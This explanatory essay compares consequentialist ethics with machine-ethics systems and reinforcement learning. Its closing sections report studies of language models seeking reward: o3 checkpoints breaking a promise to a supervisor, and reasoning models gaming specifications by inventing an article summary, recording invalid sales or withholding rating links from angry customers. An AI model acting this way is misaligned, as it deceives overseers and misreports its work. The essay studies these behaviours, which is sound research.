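A moderator who looks only two steps ahead sanctions the connector, which is the worse choice in the long run. Too little breadth can lead to the same mistake, because if she treats the extremists and the connector as one group, she can't sanction the extremists alone. The resulting loss is about 0.32. Kanwal and colleagues use the term "moral regret" for how far the chosen act falls short of what an agent with unlimited resources would do, and they compare strategies by their average regret. As with the expected shortfall of Jill's drugs, the strategy with the least average regret also has the highest expected value.

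They then describe ethical theories as strategies for different circumstances. Utilitarianism is for considering many people in moderate depth, contractualism is for considering a few people in great depth, and virtue ethics is for acting on learned dispositions when there is no time to look ahead. They admit that these descriptions are caricatures. A Kantian would also object that keeping a promise isn't a way of approximating the greatest total welfare.

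The model leaves out much of the difficulty. It assumes that the agent knows how the world works and what is valuable. Its simple formula for the computation required omits the worst cases of searching through possible plans, which made utilitarian planning intractable in the earlier results. The model also assumes that choosing the breadth and depth takes no computation. The moderator who looks two steps ahead cannot know that looking ten steps ahead would change her mind, so a real agent would face the regress again.

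### Does the criterion survive?

The usual reply to these problems is that intractability limits decision procedures but doesn't affect the criterion of rightness. Agrawal and Danks take this approach in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, keeping act consequentialism as the criterion and asking how people with limited minds should decide. They argue that people should follow moral maxims, much as chess players follow principles such as "control the centre". A player should give up the centre if she sees a way to force checkmate in three moves, and a person should break a maxim in similarly clear cases. The novice facing Karpov can use this advice even though she will never find the best move.

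The reply is consistent, and *Bounded Morality* also keeps an unlimited agent as its ideal. But Moore can use the reply as well as defenders of expected value can. Those who rejected actual value on the grounds that a criterion must agree with what a sensible person would do can't use the reply to explain why Mira should decline. They seem committed to a further step, from what the evidence supports to what the agent could work out from it with reasonable effort.

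One objection to that step is that people with the same evidence could then have different duties. A doctor with a fast computer could have a duty to choose a treatment that a colleague with the same notes, but no computer, ought to avoid. *The responsibility of bounded agents*, the abstract of a talk, endorses such variation and proposes a moral code that depends on an agent's computational architecture. Evidence-relative consequentialists already accept that two doctors can have different duties because only one has read a report, so it is hard to see why they should object if the difference comes from what the doctors can calculate.

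## What have machines built to weigh expected consequences been able to do?

Researchers in machine ethics, a field that tries to give machines ethical principles to act on, have built several programs and robots that choose by comparing consequences. These systems work only when someone has already reduced the choice to a few options with known values, and few of them calculate an expected value.

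### Jeremy

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy that applies Bentham's utilitarianism. The user enters each possible action and the name of each person it would affect. For each person, the user rates the effect on a five-level scale from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and rates its likelihood as very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

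Suppose Priya can spend Saturday visiting her grandfather or going to a friend's party.

| Person | If she visits | Score | If she goes to the party | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | Very pleasurable, very likely | +1.6 | Somewhat displeasurable, very likely | −0.8 |
| Priya | Somewhat displeasurable, somewhat likely | −0.5 | Very pleasurable, somewhat likely | +1.0 |
| Friend | Somewhat displeasurable, not very likely | −0.2 | Somewhat pleasurable, very likely | +0.8 |
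| Total | | +0.9 | | +1.0 |

Jeremy would recommend the party. If Priya decided she was not very likely to dislike the visit, the visit's total would rise to 1.2 and the recommendation would change. Jeremy also has no input for how long the feelings would last, although Bentham thought duration mattered. If her grandfather's pleasure lasted three days and every other feeling lasted one, multiplying by duration would give the visit a total of 4.1.

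The likelihood scale causes a more serious problem, because its lowest value is 0.2. Suppose Priya would have to drive to her grandfather's house, with a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian. Even the lowest likelihood gives the pedestrian's death a score of 0.2 × −2 = −0.4, which is enough to reverse the recommendation again. Anyone who entered every remote danger would hardly ever drive. Jeremy's users therefore have to judge for themselves which risks are too small to matter and leave them out.

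Anderson and colleagues conclude that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people, given the same data. They say an ideal version would do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider all possible actions. The first two advantages are real, but Jeremy compares only the actions that the user enters. It does the arithmetic, the easiest of Feldman's nine steps, but the user still has to find the options, probabilities and values.

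The three researchers moved on from Jeremy for a different reason: utilitarianism can permit violations of people's rights. Their next program, MedEthEx, advises health workers whose patients refuse treatment. It weighs duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. It learned how to rank these duties from ethicists' verdicts on four of the 18 possible cases. In one of the four, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the correct answer is to accept his decision. MedEthEx has no separate numbers for likelihood. A score of −2 for harm means that an action "will likely cause severe harm", so the user has to combine the probability and the value before entering a score.

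### A robot that simulates what will happen

A robot can predict some consequences of its own actions. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a simulator they built, called a consequence engine, that tests each of a robot's possible next actions before the robot moves. Their example is a robot and a person near a hole in the ground. The designers score the danger of each predicted result from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

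| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, bumping into the person before she reaches the hole.

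This rule doesn't add up the danger to everyone, although in the table it happens to pick the action with the lowest total, 8. If a collision scored 6 for both her and the robot, the total would be 12, more than the 10 for standing still, but the robot would still collide with her. Putting her safety before the robot's is sensible if damage to a robot matters only because of the cost of repairs.

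The rule doesn't use probabilities either. The engine assumes the person will keep walking in a straight line and predicts one result for each action. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance she will notice the hole and stop. The expected danger to her if the robot stands still is then 0.3 × 10 = 3, less than the 4 from a collision. Standing still would therefore minimise the expected danger, but the robot would run into her.

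In the experiments, a small wheeled robot stood in for the person, and the hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, that only the rescuing robot could detect. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed. The engine repeated its predictions every half second, and in that time it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, or about 30 actions for ten seconds each. Repeating the predictions so often also corrected most of the errors caused by assuming straight-line movement.

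The rescuer always avoided the hole when it was alone, and it always diverted a single robot that was heading for the hole. The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one robot about 58 per cent of the time, including both in 9 per cent of runs, and saved neither in about 14 runs. In the run that Winfield and colleagues describe in detail, the engine gave neither robot priority, and the rescuer tried to reach both but reached neither. They attribute the successes to noise, meaning small differences in when and where the robots started, which sometimes caused the engine to detect one danger before the other.

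The researchers could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. It is hard to see an ethical objection to picking one robot at random and sticking with it, which would probably have saved at least one robot more often. Like Buridan's ass, the rescuer faced two equally good options, either much better than dithering. Its engine compared only the next moves and made the comparison afresh every half second, so nothing committed the rescuer to the robot it had started towards. Comparing whole policies would have shown that switching between robots wasted time.

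Robots of this kind were still rare a few years later. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given real robots moral principles. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argues that it is practical to start with consequences because a simulation can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or virtues. Lindner and colleagues' complexity results showed that duties were easier to check, but those results took as given the moral labels that a robot's designers would have to supply.

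### HERA's causal models

A designer can also write the consequences down in advance. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library that does moral reasoning with hand-written causal models. Each model lists the actions, their possible consequences, a rule for what causes each consequence, and a whole number for how good or bad that consequence is. The utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative's consequences have a higher total.

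In one HERA example, a care robot could tell the elderly Mr. Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gives him a false belief (−1), which motivates him to exercise, and exercise makes him healthy (+5). If the robot doesn't lie, he stays unhealthy (−5). Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4, so the utilitarian principle permits the lie and forbids honesty. HERA can also apply other principles to the same model. The principle of double effect forbids the lie because Mr. Smith's false belief is the means of making him healthy. When principles disagree, a robot could signal uncertainty and ask a person what to do.

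In the model, the lie is certain to work. If lying instead makes him healthy with probability p, and honest encouragement does so with probability q, the expected values are 10p − 6 for lying and 10q − 5 for honesty. Lying is then better only if it raises his chance of becoming healthy by more than 10 percentage points. The original model implicitly sets p to 1 and q to 0, so it applies the actual-consequence view to a world whose outcomes the designer has already decided.

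HERA uses probabilities to represent a robot's uncertainty about what people value. In a deliberately silly example, baking a cake may be good (+1) or bad (−1), and killing three people may be good (+3) or bad (−3). The robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of the four combinations and updates these probabilities when it sees people praise or punish something. Lindner and colleagues then add up the probabilities of the combinations under which an action would be permissible.

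After the robot has seen someone praise a cake, the probability that cakes are good rises to 0.8. But under the utilitarian principle, baking and killing each still have a 0.5 probability of being permissible, because permissibility here depends only on whether killing is good. Baking already has the higher expected value, at (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −1) = 0.6, compared with 0 for killing. Once the robot has also seen someone punish a killing, baking ranks higher on both measures, with a 0.8 probability of being permissible.

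Choosing the action most likely to be permissible is the same mistake as choosing the drug most likely to be best. In Bykvist's animal experiment example, the reduced experiment is the cautious choice, but its probability of being permissible is 0 because it is slightly wrong on both moral theories.

### Agents that find out by trying

The agents in Stenseke and Balkenius's experiment relied on trial and error, without a simulator or a causal model. Each agent made 300 decisions, and the researchers measured how much computation each decision took by counting the algorithm's steps. All three algorithms stabilized after about 100 decisions.

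The experiment is meant to compare consequentialism with deontology, but none of the algorithms is purely deontological. Two of them choose by consequences, and the one that stores rules is a hybrid, because it has to compare consequences to find each rule. It used less computation because it reused its own answers, so the result doesn't show that following duties takes less computation than weighing consequences.

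The algorithm that chose the first action it found with a positive value could miss much better ones. If a situation offered ten actions with values drawn uniformly at random between −40 and +40, the best would be worth about 33 on average, while the first positive one it found would be worth about 20.

Trying every action is a bad way to choose between drugs, because it harms patients. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend exhaustive exploration only where no action is devastating. Their agents could also learn an action's value from a single attempt, because that value never varied. Suppose that a risky drug cures half of patients (+100) and kills the other half (−100), while a safe drug is always worth 75. An agent that tried each drug once would have a 50% chance of curing the patient given the risky one. If it did, it would prescribe that drug from then on, and its later patients would average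 0 instead of 75. To avoid this, the agent would have to try the risky drug on many patients and average the results.

### Planning with given probabilities

Some designs calculate expected value over a series of choices. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) describe one, the Utilibot, in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. This design for a household robot combines Bayesian networks with a Markov decision process to search for the policy with the highest expected utility. Their own planner also uses a decision process with known probabilities, but they don't want expected utility to be the only basis for its decisions.

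Their test case concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. He has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour that he waits. He could steal insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. If he does, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies and a 10 per cent chance that both die. With each death worth −10, the options are:

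- Steal now: (0.15 × −10) + (0.15 × −10) + (0.1 × −20) = −5
- Wait an hour, then steal if still alive: (0.6 × −10) + (0.4 × −5) = −8
- Wait both hours: 0.84 × −10 = −8.4

A planner that maximised expected utility would have Hal steal the insulin at once. Kolker and colleagues instead adapted a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome, their planner checks whether someone looking back on the decision could object, under some moral theory, that another choice could foreseeably have avoided a violation. It chooses the policy with the lowest probability of such an objection.

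In their illustration, waiting is objectionable under a utilitarian theory if Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. Stealing is objectionable under a duty not to steal whatever happens, so that objection has a probability of 1. The procedure therefore favours waiting over stealing, although waiting leads to 0.84 expected deaths and stealing to 0.5. The people responsible for the system can rank the theories, which might change the result. But the procedure considers the probability of an objection and not its seriousness, so a certain theft can count for more than a probable death.

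Kolker and colleagues object that expected utility requires a single scale for all outcomes. If an injury is worth −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which many people would deny. This is a fair criticism of those numbers, but averaging over uncertain outcomes doesn't create the problem, because it applies just as much to a utilitarian who knows exactly what will happen.

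### What the designers supplied

The systems were feasible because people had already settled most of what makes an expected value hard to find.

| System | Options | How far ahead | Probabilities of outcomes | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | Entered by the user | Up to the user | Three levels, picked by the user | Five levels, picked by the user |
| Consequence engine | About 30 movements | 10 seconds | None | Set by the designers |
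| HERA | Written into the model | A few causal steps | None | Set by the designers |
| Stenseke and Balkenius's agents | Fixed for each situation | One action | None | Revealed by trying |
| Insulin planner | Wait or steal | Two hours | Set by the designers | Set by the designers |

The only benefit of moving to expected value was that Jeremy's users and Hal's planner could work with probabilities instead of knowing what would happen. It didn't shorten the list of options, limit how far ahead anyone had to look, or provide any probabilities or values. The three systems without probabilities for outcomes didn't need expected value, because each action had one definite result.

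Systems also differ in whose probabilities they use. Jeremy uses the user's own estimates, so a user with a groundless hunch gets a recommendation based on that hunch. Jeremy therefore applies the belief-relative view, even if the user hopes for better guidance than that. The insulin planner's probabilities come from its designers, and Hal's own evidence might not support them.

Adding probabilities to the consequence engine would have made it much slower. The laptop would have needed 50 seconds, instead of half a second, to estimate the expected danger of 30 actions from 100 random simulations of each. The robots heading for the hole moved about 0.7 metres in ten seconds, so in 50 seconds they could have travelled 3.5 metres, more than the length of the arena. A hundred laptops in parallel could have done the simulations in time, but somebody would still have had to supply the probability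 that a person notices a hole.

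## Does learning to maximise expected return amount to evidence-relative consequentialism?

The programs and robots described so far mostly relied on people to supply the probabilities and values. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, usually over many attempts, and the stated aim is to maximise expected return. The mathematics is very similar to that of expected-value consequentialism, with "reward" in place of "value". But the probabilities behind the expectation may differ from those the agent's evidence supports, and a high reward may not mean a good result.

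### The parallel in the formulas

Reinforcement learning usually treats the agent's situation as an MDP. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, write R(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s, T(s, a, s′) for the probability that the next state is s′, and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1. The return from one run is the discounted total of its rewards:

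G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If a treatment brings rewards of 10, 20 and 30 in successive weeks and γ is 0.9, the return is 10 + 18 + 24.3 = 52.3.

The same policy can earn different returns on different runs, so the theory works with averages. For a given policy, V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. The Bellman equation connects them:

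Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

An action's expected return is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it could lead to. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest Q, which is the expected return if later choices are optimal too. The doctor who planned 20 weeks of treatment by working backwards used this equation without the discount.

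| Reinforcement learning | Expected-value consequentialism |
|---|---|
| Action | Option |
| One complete run | Outcome |
| Return | Value of the outcome |
| Transition probabilities | Probability of each outcome given the act |
| Q(s, a) | Expected value of the act |

The last row obscures a choice that consequentialists also face about whether to hold an agent's later behaviour fixed when evaluating an act. Suppose that Professor Procrastinate's review is worth 10 if he writes it, accepting without writing it is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. Accepting has a Q of −10 on his actual policy, which is never to write reviews, and a Q of 10 on the optimal policy. He therefore ought to decline if we hold his later behaviour fixed, and to accept if we don't. Reinforcement learning has a symbol for each Q but doesn't settle which one gives the correct answer.

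### How actual returns lead to expected value

Many systems never calculate Q for every action. They adjust the policy directly, using policy gradients. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent acts, observes the return G, and changes each adjustable number θ in its policy by

Δθ = α × G × ∂ ln π(a) / ∂θ

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took, and α is a small step size. The derivative gives the direction of change that makes that action more likely. A positive return moves the policy in that direction, and a negative return moves it the opposite way.

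Suppose a program has to prescribe one of Jill's three drugs, and it varies from patient to patient whether A or C is the cure. The program stores one preference number for each drug and starts out equally likely to prescribe any of them. With α at 0.001, its first update has these effects:

| Drug given | Result | Return | New probability of giving that drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete cure | +100 | 35.6% |
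| A | Death | −100 | 31.1% |
| B | Cure with side effects | +75 | 35.0% |

When A happens to cure the patient, the update strengthens the habit of prescribing A more than B's reliable result strengthens the habit of prescribing B. Each update therefore ranks the reckless doctor who happens to pick the cure above his careful colleague.

Over many patients, though, the deaths cancel the lucky cures. On average, the preference for a drug changes in proportion to the gap between its expected return and the policy's overall average, which is 25 at the start. A and C are 25 below that average and B is 50 above it, so the program drifts towards B. This works in general, because

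∂/∂θ Σ π(a) × Q(a) = Σ π(a) × Q(a) × ∂ ln π(a) / ∂θ

The left side is the direction in which expected return increases fastest. The right side is the average update before it is multiplied by the step size. So each update depends on an actual result, but on average the updates move towards higher expected return. If the step size is too large, a few chance results can outweigh this average tendency. With α at 0.02, a single cure would raise the probability of prescribing A to 79 per cent.

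This method avoids most of Feldman's nine steps. The program doesn't have to list possible outcomes or estimate their probabilities, because it only needs a rating of how good each result was after the event. But it needs a great many results, and in medicine each one comes from treating a patient, unless there is a good simulator.

### Learning which drug to prescribe

If the cure varies unpredictably between patients, the program eventually prescribes B, which Jill would choose without any trials. A program that began by giving each drug to 20 patients would kill about 20 of the 40 who received A or C.

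Now suppose that the cure is the same for everyone, so that either A cures every patient and C kills every patient, or the other way round. A single trial of A reveals which. With n patients, always prescribing B is worth 75n. If a doctor tries A first, there are two equally likely results:

- A is the cure. She gives it to everyone, for a total of 100n.
- A kills the first patient. She gives C to the rest, for a total of −100 + 100(n − 1).

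The average is 100(n − 1). This exceeds 75n when n is greater than 4.

| Patients | Always prescribe B | Try A on the first patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0 |
| 4 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 375 | 400 |
| 100 | 7,500 | 9,900 |

With five patients, maximising expected return therefore means accepting an even chance of killing the first to spare the others some side effects. This looks worse than it needs to because Feldman arbitrarily makes a death only eight times as bad as the side effects. If a death were valued at −10,000, the experiment would maximise expected return only with more than 202 patients. But for any finite value, some number of patients would justify it.

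An evidence-relative consequentialist in the doctor's position would get the same totals as a reinforcement learner, because an act's outcome includes its effects on later patients. Jill's original choice seemed clear partly because there was only one patient and nothing to learn. A consequentialist could reply that secret experiments destroy trust in doctors, and that the totals leave out this harm. That is true of most hospitals, but the reply wouldn't work if the experiment were certain to stay secret, and many people would still think the experiment wrong.

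The answer also depends on the discount factor, γ. If patients keep coming and each counts for γ times as much as the one before, the experiment raises expected return only when γ is above 0.75. An engineer who picks γ to make training run smoothly is also deciding how much risk the first patient should bear.

### Whose expectation is it?

In an ordinary MDP, the expectation uses the environment's real transition probabilities. Suppose A in fact cures everyone. Prescribing A then leads to recovery with probability 1, so the optimal policy is to prescribe A from the first patient, even though nobody has any evidence for doing so. The learner approaches this policy by trial and error, but which policy is optimal doesn't depend on what it has learned. On this definition, an optimal agent maximises expected value using objective chances, as Oddie and Menzies recommend, and if nothing is random,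 it does what Moore recommends.

When the cure varies between patients, B is optimal only because the program's description of each patient leaves out which drug will work. If the description included this, the optimal policy would give each patient the right drug. The probability of one half is therefore a frequency among patients with the same description. Like evidence, it depends on what the program can observe, but it is a fact about the patients, and the program may not yet have data that support it.

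Nora's choice of dose shows the difference. Her notes supported a 40 per cent probability that her patient would respond, but the true chance was 10 per cent. If the true chance were also 10 per cent for all patients with similar notes, a program that treated enough of them would learn to give no drug. On the evidence-relative view, Nora, who has treated only one, ought to give the low dose.

A POMDP agent comes closer to that view. It can't observe the true state, so it keeps a belief state, b, which gives a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every observation. The value of a policy is then

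Σ b(s) × V(s)

where V(s) is the policy's expected return if the hidden state is s. If the agent gives equal probabilities to A and C being the cure, it will prescribe B to a single patient and experiment on the first of a hundred.

The agent follows the evidence-relative view only if the evidence supports its initial belief and its model of how observations arise. If the designer, on a hunch, starts the agent off 95 per cent sure that A is the cure, it will prescribe A even to a single patient, since A will have an expected return of 90. The agent then follows the belief-relative view.

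Designers can get similar behaviour from an ordinary policy-gradient learner by giving it a memory and training it in many simulated hospitals. If A is the cure in half of them and C in the other half, the policy with the highest average return is the one the POMDP agent would choose. The mix of hospitals then serves as the initial belief, so the "evidence" is whatever the designers built into the simulator.

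### An ethical learner as a POMDP

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman apply this framework to ethics by making the true moral utility function part of the hidden state. The agent doesn't know what is valuable but can find out, much as it can find out whether a patient is ill. Like Zimmerman's theory, this approach treats uncertainty about values the same way as uncertainty about facts.

Their first example is Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd problem that Armstrong posed in 2015. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and thinks the two equally likely. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if baking is ethical, or kill three people, worth 3 if killing is ethical. The wrong choice is worth 0. The agent can also ask a companion which is ethical before it acts.

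- Bake: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Kill: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- Ask, then act on the answer: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2

The agent asks, which is sensible. But if it had nobody to ask, it would kill three people, because the example attaches no penalty to killing when killing is wrong. If wrongful killing carried a penalty of 1 per victim, killing would have an expected value of 0 and the agent would bake. The example also assumes that the two moral views measure value on the same scale, and as *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* points out, it is often unclear how designers could construct such a scale.

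Armstrong worried that an agent might avoid asking which utility function is correct. If it maximises its current mixture of plausible utility functions, it can predict that the answer will change the mixture and lead it to act badly by its present standards. In the POMDP version, the objective stays the same and only the agent's beliefs about it change, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

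In the second example, Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether she cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is no fire, the robot should take the short route, worth 10. If there is a fire, the short route has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the robot. A longer route avoids the fire, but the object has a 5 per cent chance of burning before the robot reaches it. Asking what she prefers carries a penalty of 0.5.

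| Choice if there is a fire | She prefers the object | She prefers the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6.5 | −11 |
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Ask, then take the better route | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that in a fire the robot should ask first. (The table ignores their discount on what happens after asking.) But if the robot assigns equal probability to the two preferences, asking is worth 5.6 on average, slightly less than the long route. Their value for the long route seems to leave out the penalty of 10 for losing the object. With the penalty included, the long route is worth 5.2 and asking 5.35, so asking is better. The method is sound, but the action it recommends can depend on a small difference between numbers that someone had to make up.

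They also claim that such an agent would not perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are unethical, because it only explores when exploring isn't likely to do serious harm. That is right if the agent already suspects that the experiments are terrible and expects to learn little of value from them. But this limit on exploring gives less protection than it may seem, because the fifth patient in the drug case was enough to make a potentially lethal experiment worthwhile.

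Each example has only three policies worth comparing, and solving larger POMDPs exactly is intractable. Abel and colleagues propose looking for approximate methods whose errors have a known limit. They also leave open who should teach the agent what is valuable, and what it should do when its teachers disagree.

### What a reward can't express

Maximising expected return is a way of promoting the good only if the return measures the good. A designer could instead reward an agent for increasing the number of goats in Texas, or penalise it for each lie it tells, whatever the lie's effects. An agent penalised for lying would behave rather like someone with a duty not to lie, except that it would tell one lie now to avoid telling two later.

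Even a designer who knows what is good may be unable to write it down as a reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of possible runs. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

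Equal treatment raises the same problem. Suppose a doctor sees two patients in turn and can give each of them drug X or drug Y. Either drug is acceptable as long as both patients get the same one. Let x₁ and y₁ be the rewards for giving X and Y to the first patient, and x₂ and y₂ the rewards for the second.

- Equal treatment earns x₁ + x₂ or y₁ + y₂.
- Unequal treatment earns x₁ + y₂ or y₁ + x₂.

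The two totals for equal treatment have the same sum as the two totals for unequal treatment, so no choice of rewards can make both equal-treatment totals higher than both unequal-treatment totals. The designer can fix this by including the first patient's drug in the second patient's state, so that the reward can depend on it. A consequentialist who cares about equality can therefore use reinforcement learning, but only if the state includes everything that equality depends on.

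Another of their examples poses no problem for consequentialists. No reward can favour one policy over another if the two differ only in what they do in a state that the agent never reaches. Similarly, if nobody ever asks, a person who would lie when asked produces the same results as a person who wouldn't. Someone who judges acts by their consequences has no reason to rank the first person's acts below the second's.

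Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of these tasks were inexpressible because no reward was suitable. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer needs to know where the agent will be working.

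Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified exactly what a set of preferences must be like for a Markov reward to express it. The first four conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Preferences must be complete and transitive. They must also satisfy independence, meaning that mixing two options with the same third possibility doesn't change which is better, and continuity, meaning that some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. The fifth condition concerns time. If t is the first step of a history and h is everything after it, the utility of the whole must have the form

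u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The first step can add something to the total and change how much the rest matters, but it can't reverse the ranking of two continuations. The preference for equal treatment violates this, because giving the second patient X is better than giving them Y if the first patient got X, but worse if the first got Y.

The first four axioms alone guarantee a utility for every complete history, and a reward allowed to depend on the whole history could express that utility. So expected-value consequentialism needs only those four axioms, while the standard form of reinforcement learning also assumes that value accumulates step by step. The parallel is exact only for a theory such as classical utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome is a sum of separate amounts of well-being.

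### Aims other than expected return

Some reinforcement learners don't maximise an expected sum. A hospital might want the most effective treatment whose risk of death is no more than 1 per cent. Researchers model this as a constrained MDP, and Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate independence. Suppose treatment X has a benefit of 10 and a 2 per cent risk of death, and treatment Y has a benefit of 5 and no risk. The hospital must choose Y. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether a patient gets the treatment or a harmless placebo. X then has an average benefit of 5 and a 1 per cent risk of death, which is within the limit, while Y has an average benefit of 2.5. The hospital now prefers X, although the only change was to add the same chance of a placebo to both options.

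Using several rewards at once gives designers more freedom. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of rewards can pick out that set. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra freedom requires violating at least one of their axioms.

Risk-sensitive methods also depart from expected value. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. It maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. If the first reward were equally likely to be 0 or 1, always choosing 1 would give an average return of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward would always give a return of exactly 1. If the penalty were more than 2 per unit of variance, the agent would do best to choose 0 after receiving 1, just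 as a doctor who followed this rule would neglect her second patient because the first had recovered.

That is a good argument against penalising variance, but not against every kind of caution. The cautious rule for climate policy, for instance, never favours a worse result just because it is predictable. A risk-sensitive agent can also be evidence-relative, as long as its evidence supports the probabilities it uses.

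### Does a trained policy pursue reward?

Even if training favours policies with a high expected return, the trained policy may never calculate expected return. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that policy-gradient training reinforces whatever computations led to reward. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led it to recognise rubbish and pick it up, but need not make the robot pursue reward. Turner points out that people don't generally aim to maximise their reproductive success, even though evolution selected them for it.

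He also observes that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If drug B always comes in a blue bottle during training, a program that prescribes B and a program that prescribes whatever is in the blue bottle will earn the same return, and they will differ only when the packaging changes.

Several people disputed Turner's conclusion in the comments. Paul Christiano expects that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will tend to select the reward-seeking policy. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent might come to care about the task early on, while task and reward still coincided, and then avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible if reward and task always differ slightly. For example,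 an agent that learns from human ratings can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out what the rater will like.

Turner later added that his essay concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. A program that solves the Bellman equation does compute expected returns. *When is reward ever the optimization target* also mentions the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. So the answer depends partly on the algorithm.

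Consequentialists know this as the difference between a criterion and a decision procedure. Training selects policies by their expected return, but a policy can meet that standard without using it to choose actions, just as a swimmer can rightly save a drowning child without deliberating. Turner's argument is therefore compatible with the parallel as a claim about what training favours, but it undermines the inference that a machine trained this way must deliberate like a consequentialist.

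Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether language models act on beliefs about reward. They used checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken before any safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which a grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task.

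| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. This is some evidence for Christiano's prediction, though the increase appeared only on some of the tasks that Højmark and colleagues tried, and they didn't test the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Their method also can't show whether a model pursues a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. If the documents, which were false, count as the model's evidence, then it acted on misleading evidence, as Nora would if she trusted the library report. But it was maximising the grader's approval, and its developers wanted it to keep its promises.

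### When high reward means a bad result

A system is reward hacking, or specification gaming, when it earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings that make this possible. In one, a model has to complete a set of short tasks, but the file for one of them is empty. According to the prompt, an automatic check will look only for a correctly formatted answer to every task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, a customer service agent can improve its ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers.

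Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often, though developers have since released newer models. The most relevant comparison here is between versions of the same model. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gamed the specification 32 to 170 per cent more often than the earlier version. The increase was much larger in coding tasks, which resemble the models' training.

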